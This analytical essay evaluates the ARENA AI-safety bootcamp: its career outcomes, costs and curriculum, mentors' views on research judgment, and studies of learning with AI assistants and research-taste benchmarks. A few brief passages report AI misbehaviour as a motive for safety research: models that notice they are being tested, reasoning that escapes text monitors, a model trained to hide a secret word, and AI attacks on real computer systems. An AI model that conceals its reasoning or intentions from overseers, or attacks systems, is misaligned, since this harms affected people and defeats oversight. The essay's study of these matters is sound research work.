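One of ARENA's two selection criteria is how likely an applicant is to go into AI safety, which is close to the outcome that the career figures measure. If ARENA's predictions are at all accurate, participants will do better on those figures than other applicants even if the course teaches them nothing.

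An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that 60 of the 571 applicants would find a safety job within a year without any bootcamp, and that ARENA's selection process puts 12 of them among the 27 who start. If the course had no effect, 12 of the 27 participants (44%) would still find safety jobs, compared with 48 of the other 544 applicants (9%). Someone comparing the two groups could wrongly conclude that ARENA had made people about five times as likely to find a safety job.

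Hindmarch's unpublished analysis of applicants near the admission threshold partly avoids this problem, because those just above and just below it should be similar. ARENA could also follow another comparison group, the 26 people it selected for its fifth to eighth cohorts who didn't attend the cohort they were chosen for. They had passed the same tests as the participants, so their careers would give some idea of what participants might have done without the course. The comparison would be imperfect, because three of the 26 deferred to a later cohort and one had taken another job, which isn't a random reason for not attending. But ARENA could collect the data with little more than a few emails.

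### Whether ARENA trains people for capabilities work

The skills ARENA teaches are also useful for making AI more powerful. A reader who had only skimmed the report on the second cohort raised this objection in a comment, and McDougall thought it was a valuable point that the report should have discussed properly.

He pointed to selection and added that participants had shared an office with alignment researchers and had all chosen capstones related to alignment, though ARENA hadn't required it. In the survey, participants' median estimate of their own chance of pursuing a career in technical safety was over 70%. He had also got to know each of them and thought the risk was low.

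Another commenter was concerned about the job market rather than people's intentions. People who train for safety may face less stable jobs, lower pay and fewer openings, so they could end up applying for capabilities jobs even though they would rather not. The commenter added that what people do in the first year after the course is weak evidence of what they will be doing in two or three years. Still, the commenter thought ARENA was choosing people well, based on the participants they had met.

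McDougall responded by citing the careers of the first cohort and the record of MLAB, the earlier bootcamp, which he believed had been even better at getting people into alignment. He said he would change his mind if a check a year or more later found a nontrivial fraction of the first two cohorts working in capabilities, though he thought this very unlikely.

A participant from the second cohort then said in the discussion that there was a good chance they would work in capabilities the following year. They mostly preferred alignment and were applying to several labs, but had been wholly or partly without funding for several months. If that continued, they would need a job, and they had reasons to prefer capabilities to quantitative trading or work outside machine learning. They didn't blame ARENA. They thought that McDougall had taken reasonable steps, and that any course that produces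 competent technical researchers will also qualify them for capabilities work.

This is only one case, but it matches what the second commenter described. It suggests that ARENA's careful selection can't fully solve the problem, because someone can be sincere about safety and still need to pay rent. More funding for safety research might do more to keep such people in the field than a stricter interview.

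ARENA's reports on later cohorts don't include the check that McDougall proposed. Some evidence comes from MATS. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* found three people who had finished the program before winter 2023–24 and described themselves as working on AI capabilities. Two worked on pretraining at Anthropic, and one of them also worked on alignment. The third worked on safety-related start-ups at an incubator. So even if ARENA ran a follow-up survey, it would have to decide what counts as capabilities work.

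### What the bootcamp costs

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, first supported ARENA in February 2023 with $18,800. Two larger grants followed that May. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support* (2023) records a grant of $146,165 to the organisation AI Safety Support for the programme. Open Philanthropy also gave $223,569 to Conjecture, an AI company that was to host it. In November Open Philanthropy announced another £100,000.

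Open Philanthropy recommended £245,895 for 2024. The 2025 grant was more than three times as large. Open Philanthropy first announced it as £817,200, and Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) gives the revised amount as £845,790.

Dividing the grants by the number of participants gives a rough cost per person, in dollars at the exchange rates the funder used:

| Grant | Amount | Cohorts it probably paid for | Participants | Cost per person |
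|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 (two grants) | $369,734 | 2.0 | At least 16 | At most $23,100 |
| November 2023 | $127,350 | 3.0 | 11 | $11,600 |
| July 2024 | $318,272 | 4.0 | 33 | $9,600 |
| January 2025 | $1,037,061 | 5.0, 6.0 and 7.0 | 84 | $12,300 |

The calculation assumes that each grant paid only for those cohorts, that ARENA spent all of it, and that there was no other funding. Which grant paid for which cohort is a guess based on their dates, except for the seventh cohort, which ARENA describes as part of its 2025 grant period. Some of the money may have gone towards the free exercises and the new website, in which case the bootcamp cost less. The figures also leave out any income participants gave up during the five weeks.

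O'Rourke and McDougall themselves considered the second cohort quite expensive. They expected to get most of the value on a much smaller budget, partly because desks at LISA would be cheaper. TARA's figure of 900 Australian dollars per person is far lower, but it excludes organisers' time and housing.

A reader of the report on the fourth cohort complained that ARENA's value was impossible to judge without knowing its cost. The reader also objected to ARENA's description of the course as a comparatively low-cost way to test whether alignment engineering suits someone, since people could attend a hackathon instead of a five-week, all-expenses-paid programme.

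ARENA replied that it was among the most cost-effective technical safety programmes, but gave no figure. It argued that its participants were highly selected, that it paid no stipends, and that four people had gone straight into safety roles while 24 more were pursuing them. It also said a hackathon serves a different purpose because it can't offer four weeks of training and a project. Another reader then found the £245,895 grant and posted it.

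The reader was right that a weekend is a far cheaper way to test fit for anyone who quickly discovers that they dislike the work. ARENA's point about stipends concerns marginal cost, the cost of adding one more participant. This is lower than the averages in the table because an extra person needs travel, housing and meals but not another curriculum. Whether the course is good value still depends on how many people do useful safety work because of it.

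The estimated cost per position depends heavily on how one counts. The fifth, sixth and seventh cohorts reported 12 confirmed positions between them, at about $86,000 each if ARENA deserved credit for all of them. But most of the fifth cohort's eight positions predated the course, so at least five should be excluded. That leaves seven or fewer, at a cost of at least $148,000 each. Including jobs that participants found later would lower the estimate, as would including any value from the free exercises, but ARENA hasn't published the numbers needed for either.

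## What research mentors say exercises can teach

Career figures show where people went after ARENA, but not how well they could do research when they got there. Mentors see more of this because they watch newcomers choose experiments and interpret the results. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, gives the most detailed account in his guide for newcomers, last updated in September 2025. In his call for research fellows that summer, *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, he reported having mentored 50 junior researchers in three years.

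Nanda isn't a neutral judge of ARENA. Its interpretability exercises started from his tutorials, and McDougall works with him at Google DeepMind and gave feedback on the guide. The guide also invites readers to apply to Nanda's stream at MATS, the group of fellows he supervises there. That he calls ARENA's tutorials "fantastic" is therefore weak evidence of their quality. His advice to do only a few of them and then stop is more credible, since he has no obvious reason to discourage people from using material based on his own.

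### A month of basics, then research

Nanda recommends three stages:

1. Learn the basics for at most a month of full-time work, or about 200 hours. Cover many topics quickly instead of mastering a few.
2. Do small research projects of one to five days each, for two to four weeks. Treat them as throwaway practice.
3. Work in sprints of one to two weeks. After each sprint, review what happened and switch to another problem unless the project is going very well.

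He warns people not to expect to feel "done" after the first month. They can go back for missing background when a project requires it, and by then they will know why they need it. He thinks academics in particular tend to spend months reading papers before they write any code.

His advice on ARENA is similarly selective:

| Exercise set | Nanda's advice |
|---|---|
| 1.1, building GPT-2 | Coding a simple transformer is essential, and this set is a great way to do it |
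| 1.2, TransformerLens and induction heads | Essential, especially the first three parts |
| 1.4.1, activation patching and indirect objects | Recommended |
| Sparse autoencoders (then numbered 1.3.2) | Worthwhile, but skim or skip the first part and don't worry about training one |

At a day or two per set, this comes to four to eight days. The eighth cohort's complaint about getting through only half of the interpretability week therefore looks less serious by Nanda's standard, if that half included the material he prioritizes. His priorities for set 1.2 leave out its most demanding part, where students find the induction mechanism in the model's weights.

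He also lists four techniques that newcomers should be able to code on a small model, with help from an AI if they need it: activation patching, linear probing, using a sparse autoencoder, and finding the text that most strongly activates part of a model. ARENA had no exercise set on linear probing until early 2026, so someone who relied only on the course in 2025 would have missed one of the four.

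An ARENA capstone is as long as one of Nanda's small projects. A newcomer who spent three weeks on three-day projects would complete five, each time choosing a problem, getting stuck and deciding whether to continue. ARENA participants do this once, or twice if their cohort has a hackathon. They leave the bootcamp near the start of the second stage of Nanda's plan.

### Skills that take minutes and skills that take months

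Nanda sorts research skills by how long feedback takes. Code either runs or fails within minutes. It may take weeks to learn whether an experiment was the right one to do next, and months to learn whether an idea was good. He advises learning the fast skills first and finding ways around the slow ones. For example, a beginner who can't yet come up with good ideas can extend a published paper or take a problem from a mentor.

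Some parts of a skill are quicker to learn than others. People can learn to read a plot in minutes, but learning to judge whether it supports a conclusion takes longer, and learning to recognise a result that looks convincing but doesn't support the claim at all takes longer still.

The table places ARENA's tasks on this scale. The placements follow from Nanda's categories, though he hasn't classified the exercises himself.

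| ARENA task | Main skills it practises | Usual wait for feedback in research |
|---|---|---|
| Building GPT-2 | Writing and debugging code | Minutes to hours |
| Finding induction heads | Running an experiment and reading one result | Minutes to hours |
| Patching the indirect object circuit | The same, plus judging what a result supports | Hours to days |
| Interpreting a sparse autoencoder's latents | Forming and testing an explanation with no model answer | Hours to days |
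| Linear probes | Weighing results that conflict | Days |
| Diagnosing a failed steering vector | Finding a subtle fault | Days to weeks |
| Science of misalignment | Designing experiments that separate two explanations | Days |
| Capstone | Exploring, setting priorities, changing course and writing up | Days to weeks |
| Choosing the capstone problem | Having and judging ideas | Months |

ARENA's tests usually catch a coding mistake within seconds, far sooner than a researcher could expect to find it. Students therefore get a lot of practice fixing errors but little practice suspecting one when everything seems to work.

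The capstone requires skills with both fast and slow feedback, but it ends before participants can get feedback on the slowest ones. Someone who picked a poor problem may not find out until weeks after going home, if at all.

Nanda also suggests several exercises for slow skills, crediting the interpretability researcher Chris Olah for inspiration. Before a meeting, a student can write down what they expect their mentor to say, then compare it with what the mentor says. They can also list at least 20 research ideas, rate each out of 10, and ask the mentor to rate them too. A student without a mentor can read a paper's introduction and predict its methods and main results before reading on. The student gets an answer within minutes or hours, but it is only another researcher's judgment. Nanda warns that many mentors aren't great researchers and may have poor taste.

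These suggestions weaken the claim that exercises can't teach judgment. ARENA could adapt the last suggestion for set 1.4.1 with almost no new code. Each pair would choose a metric and a way to corrupt the prompts, then try both before seeing what Wang and colleagues did. Some pairs would presumably average over sentences from the same task, as the researchers did at first, and discover why this hides two classes of heads.

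### Why fluent coding might lead to judgment

The argument for starting with engineering is that it lets people run more experiments. People develop judgment by making a decision, seeing how it turns out and adjusting, and they get few chances to do this if each experiment takes a day to code.

Researchers who run experiments faster get more surprises to learn from. In an invented example, two researchers each have an 80-hour sprint, and one result in ten contradicts what they expected. The one who needs eight hours per experiment gets 10 results and one surprise, while the one who needs two hours gets 40 results and four surprises. Nanda assumes something like the faster pace when he suggests aiming for a new plot every few minutes if experiments run quickly, and changing approach after two hours without learning anything. A person who needs two hours just to attach a hook can't work this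 way.

Fluency also determines which doubts are quick enough to be worth checking. Nanda gives the example of a published method for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Its creators thought it worked by using a meaningful direction in the model's activations, but later researchers found that a random direction did just as well, because the method worked by adding a vector large enough to disrupt the model. A researcher who can swap in a random vector in two minutes will probably try it, while one who would need an afternoon will find it easier to assume that the direction matters.

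Running more experiments won't help people who never review their choices. Nanda recommends spending at least an hour after every small project reviewing what worked, what went wrong and what to do differently. ARENA's exercises can't easily include this review because students make few of the choices themselves.

Engineering skill matters for getting hired as well as for learning. Weak engineering is one of the most common reasons Nanda's team turns down otherwise promising researchers. Nanda helps make those decisions, so this is good evidence of what the team wants. But he distinguishes working fluently in a notebook from working in a large codebase shared by hundreds of people. He thinks his recommended curriculum, including the ARENA sets, is enough for independent research and often for academic labs, but that most industry labs expect much more.

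ARENA's notebooks mainly teach the first kind of engineering. For the second, Nanda suggests working on larger codebases and programming with someone more experienced. ARENA participants program in pairs, and some have years of experience as software engineers, so participants paired with them may learn some of the second kind.

### How exercises can stand in for research

Nanda divides a research project into four phases: choosing a problem, exploring it, testing a hypothesis, and writing up the result. He often spends more than half of a project trying to work out what is happening and what the plan should be. Students skip this work in most of ARENA's core exercises, because someone else has already explored the problem and formed the hypothesis.

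He finds that newcomers struggle with exploration because they feel they should always have a plan. A hundred hours of exercises could strengthen that feeling, because each exercise comes with a next step. Someone used to having a next step may take ordinary confusion as a sign that they are bad at research, or that they need another course.

Exercises can also mislead people about how often a promising result is true. Nanda tells newcomers to treat every result as false until they have tried hard to disprove it, and to be especially suspicious of exciting ones. Suppose one in five of a researcher's hunches is true, and a quick check supports 90% of the true ones but also 20% of the false ones. Of 100 hunches, the check supports 18 true ones and 16 false ones, so a hunch that passes has a 53% chance of being true. Passing a second, independent check of the same quality would raise this to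 84%.

In set 1.2, by contrast, the hunch is always true, so a student who stops after one check is still right. Nobody at ARENA tells students to expect this in research, but the exercises reward them for stopping early. Avoiding false conclusions seems hard even for experienced researchers. Nanda is sure that at least one paper he co-authored in the previous year or two is substantially false.

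Exercises also offer the satisfaction of finishing. The next set is always available and has a known end, whereas a first research project may produce nothing. ARENA's interpretability chapter has twelve sets, and Nanda thinks four are enough to start with. The progress trackers that ARENA plans could help people who study alone keep going, but they could also encourage someone to complete all twelve sets when they would learn more by stopping and trying a project.

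ARENA's newest exercises make this choice harder, because they cover several things that Nanda had suggested as projects:

| Nanda's suggested project, September 2025 | Related ARENA set, early 2026 |
|---|---|
| Repeat *The Geometry of Truth* on a newer model and try to break the probes | 1.3.1, linear probes |
| Find the secret word that a model has learned to hide | 1.3.4, activation oracles |
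| Use an attribution graph to form a hypothesis, then test it another way | 1.4.2, attribution graphs |
| Explore models with emergent misalignment | 4.1, emergent misalignment |
| Study which steps matter in a model's reasoning | 4.3, reasoning model interpretability |

A newcomer given the secret-word model in 2025 would have had to decide which methods to try, while a student in set 1.3.4 gets instructions for using an oracle. The set teaches a more advanced technique and probably wastes less time, but the student doesn't have to decide what to do when a method fails.

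Students can get some of it back by treating the set as the first day of a longer project. The linear probes set ends roughly where Nanda's suggested project begins. After reproducing the original result on Llama-2-13B, a student could switch to a newer model, choose harder statements and see where the probes stop working. Students need no extra teaching for this, but they do have to be willing to work beyond the notebook.

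### Whether the exercises teach dated questions

Nanda thinks interpretability is prone to fads. A topic becomes popular for a year or so, researchers make some progress and find its limits, and the field moves on. Newcomers often don't notice because the old papers are still the ones with the best tutorials. In the guide, he put three kinds of work in this category:

- explaining toy models trained on simple algorithmic tasks, including his own work on "grokking" (a model's sudden shift from memorising its training data to solving the task in general)
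- finding circuits by changing attention heads or layers, as in the indirect object paper
- making small improvements to sparse autoencoders, or applying them to a new task just to see what happens

He acknowledged that the third was the most controversial, and that this fad was only just ending. His list covers much of the material that ARENA built its interpretability chapter on. The monthly problems that O'Rourke and McDougall started resemble the first item, since they also asked people to explain small trained models.

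He objects to circuit-finding because it rarely led to an obvious next step. Once researchers knew which heads carried out a task, they still had parts with no clear individual meaning, and their explanation was usually too simple. He thinks finding a circuit is no longer enough for a new contribution, and that researchers should use the circuit to discover something less obvious about the model.

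Nevertheless, Nanda lists activation patching among the essential techniques and recommends the ARENA set that teaches it. These views are consistent because a method can remain useful after interest in the question that made it famous has faded. For example, he suggests that beginners practise patching by extending a paper on how models refuse harmful requests. They would apply the same code as in set 1.4.1 to a question with more practical value.

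He also deliberately put his warning about fads after the advice on small projects, because he doesn't want beginners to worry about novelty while they are learning to run experiments. An old question is good practice for a week, but it becomes a problem when someone who enjoyed the exercise spends the next three months on it. O'Rourke and McDougall had this risk in mind when they wondered whether good tutorials were drawing people into interpretability.

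The two research groups behind most of the original exercises have since changed direction. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, McDougall, Lewis Smith and five others wrote that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. It now picks problems that matter for safety and tests its progress on tasks with measurable results. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said he had been influenced by Anthropic's research on whether a model realises it is being tested.

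Anthropic's team followed a year later. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey gives two practical reasons. One is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the text may miss something. The other is that AI systems have misbehaved in serious ways, including attacks on real computer systems, and Anthropic needs to find out why.

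Some of ARENA's 2026 material fits these priorities well. The linear probes and activation oracle sets teach ways to monitor a model's internal state, and the science of misalignment set gives practice in investigating bad behaviour. The fit is unlikely to be a coincidence, since McDougall co-wrote the DeepMind post and finished the new sets soon afterwards.

But the course took time to catch up. According to MATS's *Neel Nanda*, a profile for prospective fellows, Nanda has been more pessimistic about ambitious interpretability since mid-2024. ARENA's big expansion came about a year and a half later. Until then, its students mostly learned interpretability through a research programme that Nanda, who wrote its original tutorials, no longer thought very promising, and most of them had no way to learn of his doubts from the exercises.

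The older questions may also still be open. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers should go back to studying a network's own neurons and circuits. Much of the field had given up on this because individual neurons seemed to serve several unrelated functions, and superposition was the leading explanation. Cammarata argues that this explanation was wrong for InceptionV1, the image model that supplied the best-known examples. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but at least 99% were after ordinary improvements to the model's design, with its size and training data unchanged.

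If this holds for language models too, ARENA's superposition exercises describe something that certainly happens in a toy model but matters less in real ones than students might assume, and its circuit exercises become more relevant. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) offers some support. Single neurons in language models detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

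Work on sparse autoencoders has also continued. Nine months after Nanda described it as a fading trend, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026, *Circuits Updates*) were developing a new version of the autoencoder in a fellowship at Anthropic.

Nanda's list is a well-informed opinion that could itself go out of date. He presents it as a nudge and tells readers to ignore it if they have good reasons. Newcomers lack the judgment to tell whether their reasons are good, and a course can't solve that by choosing newer topics. It could at least date each exercise and explain who still works on the question, who has stopped, and why.

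### What fellowships and employers look for

ARENA selects people with a coding test and an interview. Nanda asks applicants to his MATS stream to do a small research project. In the 2025 round, applicants chose an interpretability problem, spent about 12 hours on it (20 at most) and sent him a write-up, with up to two more hours for a summary. They could prepare for as long as they liked beforehand. Nanda let them use AI for code and writing because he wanted to know how well they would work with the tools they would really use.

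A good application states a hypothesis, gathers evidence for and against it, and explains both clearly. Besides technical skill, Nanda values choosing an interesting problem and doubting one's own results, and ideally he learns something new from the application. Applicants without an idea can still take one from his long list.

Someone who had completed only ARENA's core exercises would find the coding in this task familiar but most of the decisions new. The capstone is much better preparation because it has the same basic form as this task.

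Nanda then invites about 32 applicants to a five-week online programme. It is as long as ARENA but organised very differently:

| | ARENA | Nanda's exploration phase |
|---|---|---|
| Early weeks | Four full-time weeks of lectures and exercises | Three part-time weeks of self-directed study and small projects |
| Final part | A capstone week shared with careers events | A two-week, full-time research sprint in pairs |
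| What follows | Participants apply elsewhere | About eight people continue to a 12-week research phase |

Nanda admits people to the research phase based largely on their sprints. Each pair then meets him for an hour and a half a week while writing a paper. That is 18 hours over 12 weeks, or less than 4% of their time if they work 40 hours a week. He thinks so little time can make a big difference because research taste can be applied quickly even though it takes a long time to acquire. A mentor may need only a minute to see that an experiment the fellow was about to spend a week on can't answer the question.

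One example is an October 2026 project in *Circuits Updates*, in which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved the Jacobian lens, a tool for reading which concepts a model represents in its middle layers. The original tool averages measurements from many positions in a text. Ayonrinde, a fellow at Anthropic, led the work on a version that groups similar activations, fits each group separately, and in practice mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. A good ARENA graduate could easily write the code, but recognising that a few very noisy positions were spoiling the average was harder. Lindsey, who mentored Ayonrinde, had helped create the original tool and so was an expert on its weaknesses.

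Other MATS streams rely less on open-ended work. According to MATS (2026), most people finish its general application in one to two hours. MATS describes the strongest candidates as committed to its mission, with good references and a record of research or relevant skill. Later steps may include coding tests and samples of research work. Coding tests measure roughly what ARENA teaches, so the course may help more with these streams than with Nanda's.

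MATS applicants disagree about how much the written answers matter. *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, by an applicant with little background in AI safety who applied to nine streams, describes them as extremely important. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* concludes that they mattered less than the applicant had expected and that having more exciting safety research to show would have helped. Both applicants were guessing at other people's decisions from a single round of applications. They agree with Nanda, though, that completing a course isn't what gets someone in. He tells newcomers that good public research is their best credential because it is hard to fake.

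Anthropic (2026) has gone furthest in putting judgment before engineering. Its Residency, a paid research placement of six weeks to six months, is open to professors, company founders and senior engineers who have never worked in machine learning. Residents learn machine learning after they arrive. Anthropic reasons that as AI models improve, research depends more on setting a direction and knowing which questions deserve the effort.

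This reverses ARENA's order. The argument comes from an advertisement, which has reason to flatter the senior people it is aimed at, but Anthropic presumably believes it, since it is offering them the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. Nanda is less confident that judgment carries over. He warns researchers from other fields that interpretability is different enough that they will have to relearn some of their instincts. Anthropic doesn't rely entirely on residents' judgment either, since they work on problems that its own researchers have outlined.

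### What mentors are in a position to know

Mentors and employers can reliably say what they select for and which mistakes they often see, but they know much less about how the same people would have done without a course or fellowship.

Nanda reports that five of the eight fellows in his stream's eighth cohort started with minimal interpretability experience and were doing extremely well halfway through. This suggests that people don't need long training in the subject before mentored research. But all eight had passed a very competitive selection process, and Nanda had chosen them for the qualities he hoped to develop. Exercises might have been more or less useful to the people he rejected.

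Testimonials are even weaker evidence. In its call for the summer 2026 cohort, MATS quotes Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research and a former fellow, as saying that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". Hobbhahn knows better than anyone what he would have done otherwise, so his claim deserves some weight. But MATS chose the quote for an advertisement, and it would be unlikely to quote a fellow who thought the programme had made no difference.

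None of these mentors has compared newcomers who worked through ARENA with similar newcomers who didn't. Nanda's applications would be a good place to start, because all applicants do the same kind of task within the same time limit. A grader who didn't know which applicants had used ARENA could score their code separately from their choice of problem and their attempts to prove themselves wrong. If ARENA users wrote better code but did no better on the other two, that would suggest newcomers still have to learn judgment after the exercises.

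## Experiments on guided practice and AI coding help

Neither ARENA's reports nor the published accounts of TARA and ARBOx include a randomised controlled trial. Hindmarch's unpublished comparison of applicants near the admission threshold comes closest, but it measured what people did afterwards, not what they had learned. The most similar experiments were on school pupils, apprentices and working programmers who were learning other things.

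### When guidance helps and when it gets in the way

A worked example is a problem shown with its full solution. In a typical experiment, one group studies worked examples while another practises on the same problems unaided, and then both take a test. *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri et al., 2023) combined 55 studies and found an average advantage of 0.48 standard deviations for worked examples. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student with worked examples would score higher than about 68% of the students without them. The usual explanation is that beginners who are searching for a solution have little attention left for learning the method.

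The advantage of worked examples can reverse as people learn. In *When Problem Solving Is Superior to Studying Worked Examples* (2001), Kalyuga, Chandler and colleagues taught trade apprentices to write equations for relay circuits. Worked examples were better at first, but after enough training the apprentices learned more by solving problems. In *A Cornerstone of Adaptivity* (2025), Tetzlaff and colleagues pooled 60 experiments on this reversal. Learners who knew little did about 0.5 standard deviations better with more help, and learners who knew a lot did about 0.4 better with less.

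ARENA's exercises fall between worked examples and open problems. Students fill gaps in mostly working code, and they can open the solution. Someone with ten years of Python experience may never have seen an attention head, and so can be an expert at one line of an exercise and a beginner at the next. The experimental results support heavy guidance in set 1.2 and much less by the end of the week. But the tests mostly used problems like the ones taught, so they provide little evidence on whether guidance helps people choose a problem.

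### Trying a problem before the lesson

*When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works* (Sinha and Kapur, 2021) is a meta-analysis of 53 studies in which every student got both a problem and a lesson, and only the order differed. Students who tried the problem first did 0.36 standard deviations better on conceptual understanding and transfer to new problems (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51). The advantage rose to 0.58 in studies that closely followed productive failure, a method in which students invent several solutions, usually wrong or incomplete, and the teacher then compares them with the standard one. Kapur developed this method, so he was partly reviewing his own idea.

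This is consistent with the research on worked examples, which mostly concerns how to practise after some teaching. Struggling with a problem can prepare people for an explanation even if it is a slow way to learn without one.

ARENA could present a problem before the usual lecture. Pairs of participants would see a model's loss fall suddenly on repeated random tokens, then spend half an hour proposing mechanisms and tests before anyone mentions induction heads. ARENA already assigns partners by algorithm, so it could also randomly assign half the pairs to the usual order and compare the two groups on a new problem a week later. This randomized trial would evaluate only that lesson, not the whole bootcamp.

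The meta-analysis may be a limited guide to ARENA because most of its studies took place in schools and universities, often over a few lessons in mathematics or science, while ARENA's participants are selected adults who study full time. More importantly, Sinha and Kapur found that the trend favoured teaching first for skills that apply across subjects, and doubting one's own results is at least partly such a skill. The meta-analysis is therefore better evidence about how to teach activation patching than about how to teach research judgment.

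### Learning a library with an assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a trial much closer to what ARENA's students do. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once, and randomly gave half of them an AI assistant to use while learning it. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, could see the participant's code and could write a complete answer on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two exercises with starter code and short explanations, similar to a small ARENA notebook, and then took a quiz without AI.

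Of the 52 participants, 29 had been coding for at least seven years, although InfoQ (2026) described the group as mostly junior. The group's coding experience is fairly similar to that of ARENA's software engineers.

The group with the AI assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without it averaged 67%. The difference is 0.74 standard deviations, so a random person without the assistant would outscore a random person with it about 70% of the time. With only 26 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15 percentage points, not 17. The assistant saved about two minutes on average, which could easily be chance. The group without it scored higher on the quiz even though four of its members ran out of time on the second exercise.

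The gap was largest on debugging questions. People without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them, which Shen and Tamkin think is why they learned more. The group without the assistant also rated their own learning higher, while both groups enjoyed the exercises. This gives mild support for using ARENA's skill surveys to measure learning, and less for using its enjoyment scores.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the people with the assistant by how they had used it:

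| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only conceptual questions and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
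| Repeatedly had it find or check errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the group without AI. The other twelve averaged 33%. But these groups are small, and because people chose their own approach, those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. The trial shows that access to an assistant reduced learning under these conditions, but not that asking better questions would have prevented the loss.

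The study's conditions also differed from ARENA's. Shen and Tamkin told everyone to work as fast as possible, paid a flat fee and gave the quiz straight away. An ARENA student has more reason to learn and can return to an exercise the next day, although a student halfway through a long notebook late in the afternoon is also under some pressure to finish.

### Using a chatbot as a tutor

Nanda's advice for people working through ARENA matches the approaches that scored better. He tells them to use a chatbot in a browser, only as a tutor, and not to copy and paste code, because the goal is to learn rather than to complete exercises. He advises them to try writing code with a new library themselves before asking for help. He also suggests explaining a technique to the chatbot and asking for criticism. He recommends pretending that someone else wrote the explanation, since chatbots tend to flatter.

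For research he gives nearly the opposite advice. He thinks people who don't make AI a core part of their coding are making a mistake, and he credits better models with much of his MATS fellows' improvement over one six-month period. He still recommends rewriting key experiments by hand before publishing them if an AI wrote most of the code.

McDougall's newer advice is to use a language model to get through the material faster and do only the worthwhile exercises by hand. This is harder to reconcile with the trial, because students probably learn little from the exercises they leave to the model. That's fine for code that loads a dataset, but much less so for the hook that patches an activation.

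A larger experiment also supports using AI as a tutor. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such trials, describes a GPT-4 trial with about 1,000 school pupils. Pupils with an ordinary chat version did 48% better in practice than those without it, but 17% worse in a later exam where nobody had AI. A second version, which gave hints instead of answers, largely avoided this harm. The review also notes that no study has linked, at a meaningful scale, how individuals use general-purpose assistants to what they can later do unaided.

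*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) provides longer-term, observational evidence. It follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest site, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice looked more like AI-assisted practice generally improved more slowly, but this wasn't true of users on the rosters of two elite contests, the ICPC and the IOI. The paper suggests that contests without AI select people who use it to support their practice rather than replace it. ARENA's participants have also passed a coding test, so they may cope better than most, but Shen and Tamkin found a gap at every level of coding experience.

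### Scoring the choice of experiments

If exercises leave out research judgment, it would help to measure it. Two recent tests try to do this. Both were built for AI models but also have results from human researchers.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, divide research taste into picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. They test the last two. The person or model taking the test, called the Researcher, gets one of eight machine-learning problems, such as how to choose training data, and then repeats three steps:

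1. The Researcher describes an experiment in words.
2. A separate AI, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the result.
3. The Researcher reads the report and decides what to try next.

This continues until the experiments have used 40 hours of computing on one GPU or 120 hours have passed. The Researcher never writes experiment code, so being a fast programmer is no advantage.

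The score is a ratio called the compute multiplier:

multiplier = GPU hours the expert needed / GPU hours the Researcher needed

with both measured at the same quality of result. If an expert's best result took 40 hours and someone else matches it in 20, that person's multiplier is 2. Twenty-four human experts took part, with at least two on each problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt. The top model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It cost $282 per run on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

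The strongest experts were still better than Claude Fable 5.1 at judging whether a result was real. They first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. ARENA's exercises seldom require this kind of checking, and an instructor could teach it in an afternoon.

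TasteVal also gives the Researcher a reliable score to aim for, which is rare in real research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two models on four of the problems, the models' multipliers roughly halved, although four problems are too few to rule out chance.

### Scoring the choice between proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests a skill closer to choosing a research problem. The test-taker reads two AI-written proposals for AI safety research and picks the better one. The correct answer is the one an experienced researcher preferred.

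Ten researchers with between six months and four years of safety experience provided the answers. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Before the discussions, their preferences agreed with those of other researchers only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs of proposals for which a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had given scores at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers agree with the answers on the remaining 92 pairs 77% of the time.

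The best model in August, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and most others were close to chance. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. Baig and colleagues found that Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals responded to different research questions. When both proposals responded to the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how well each proposal answered it, despite instructions not to focus on that.

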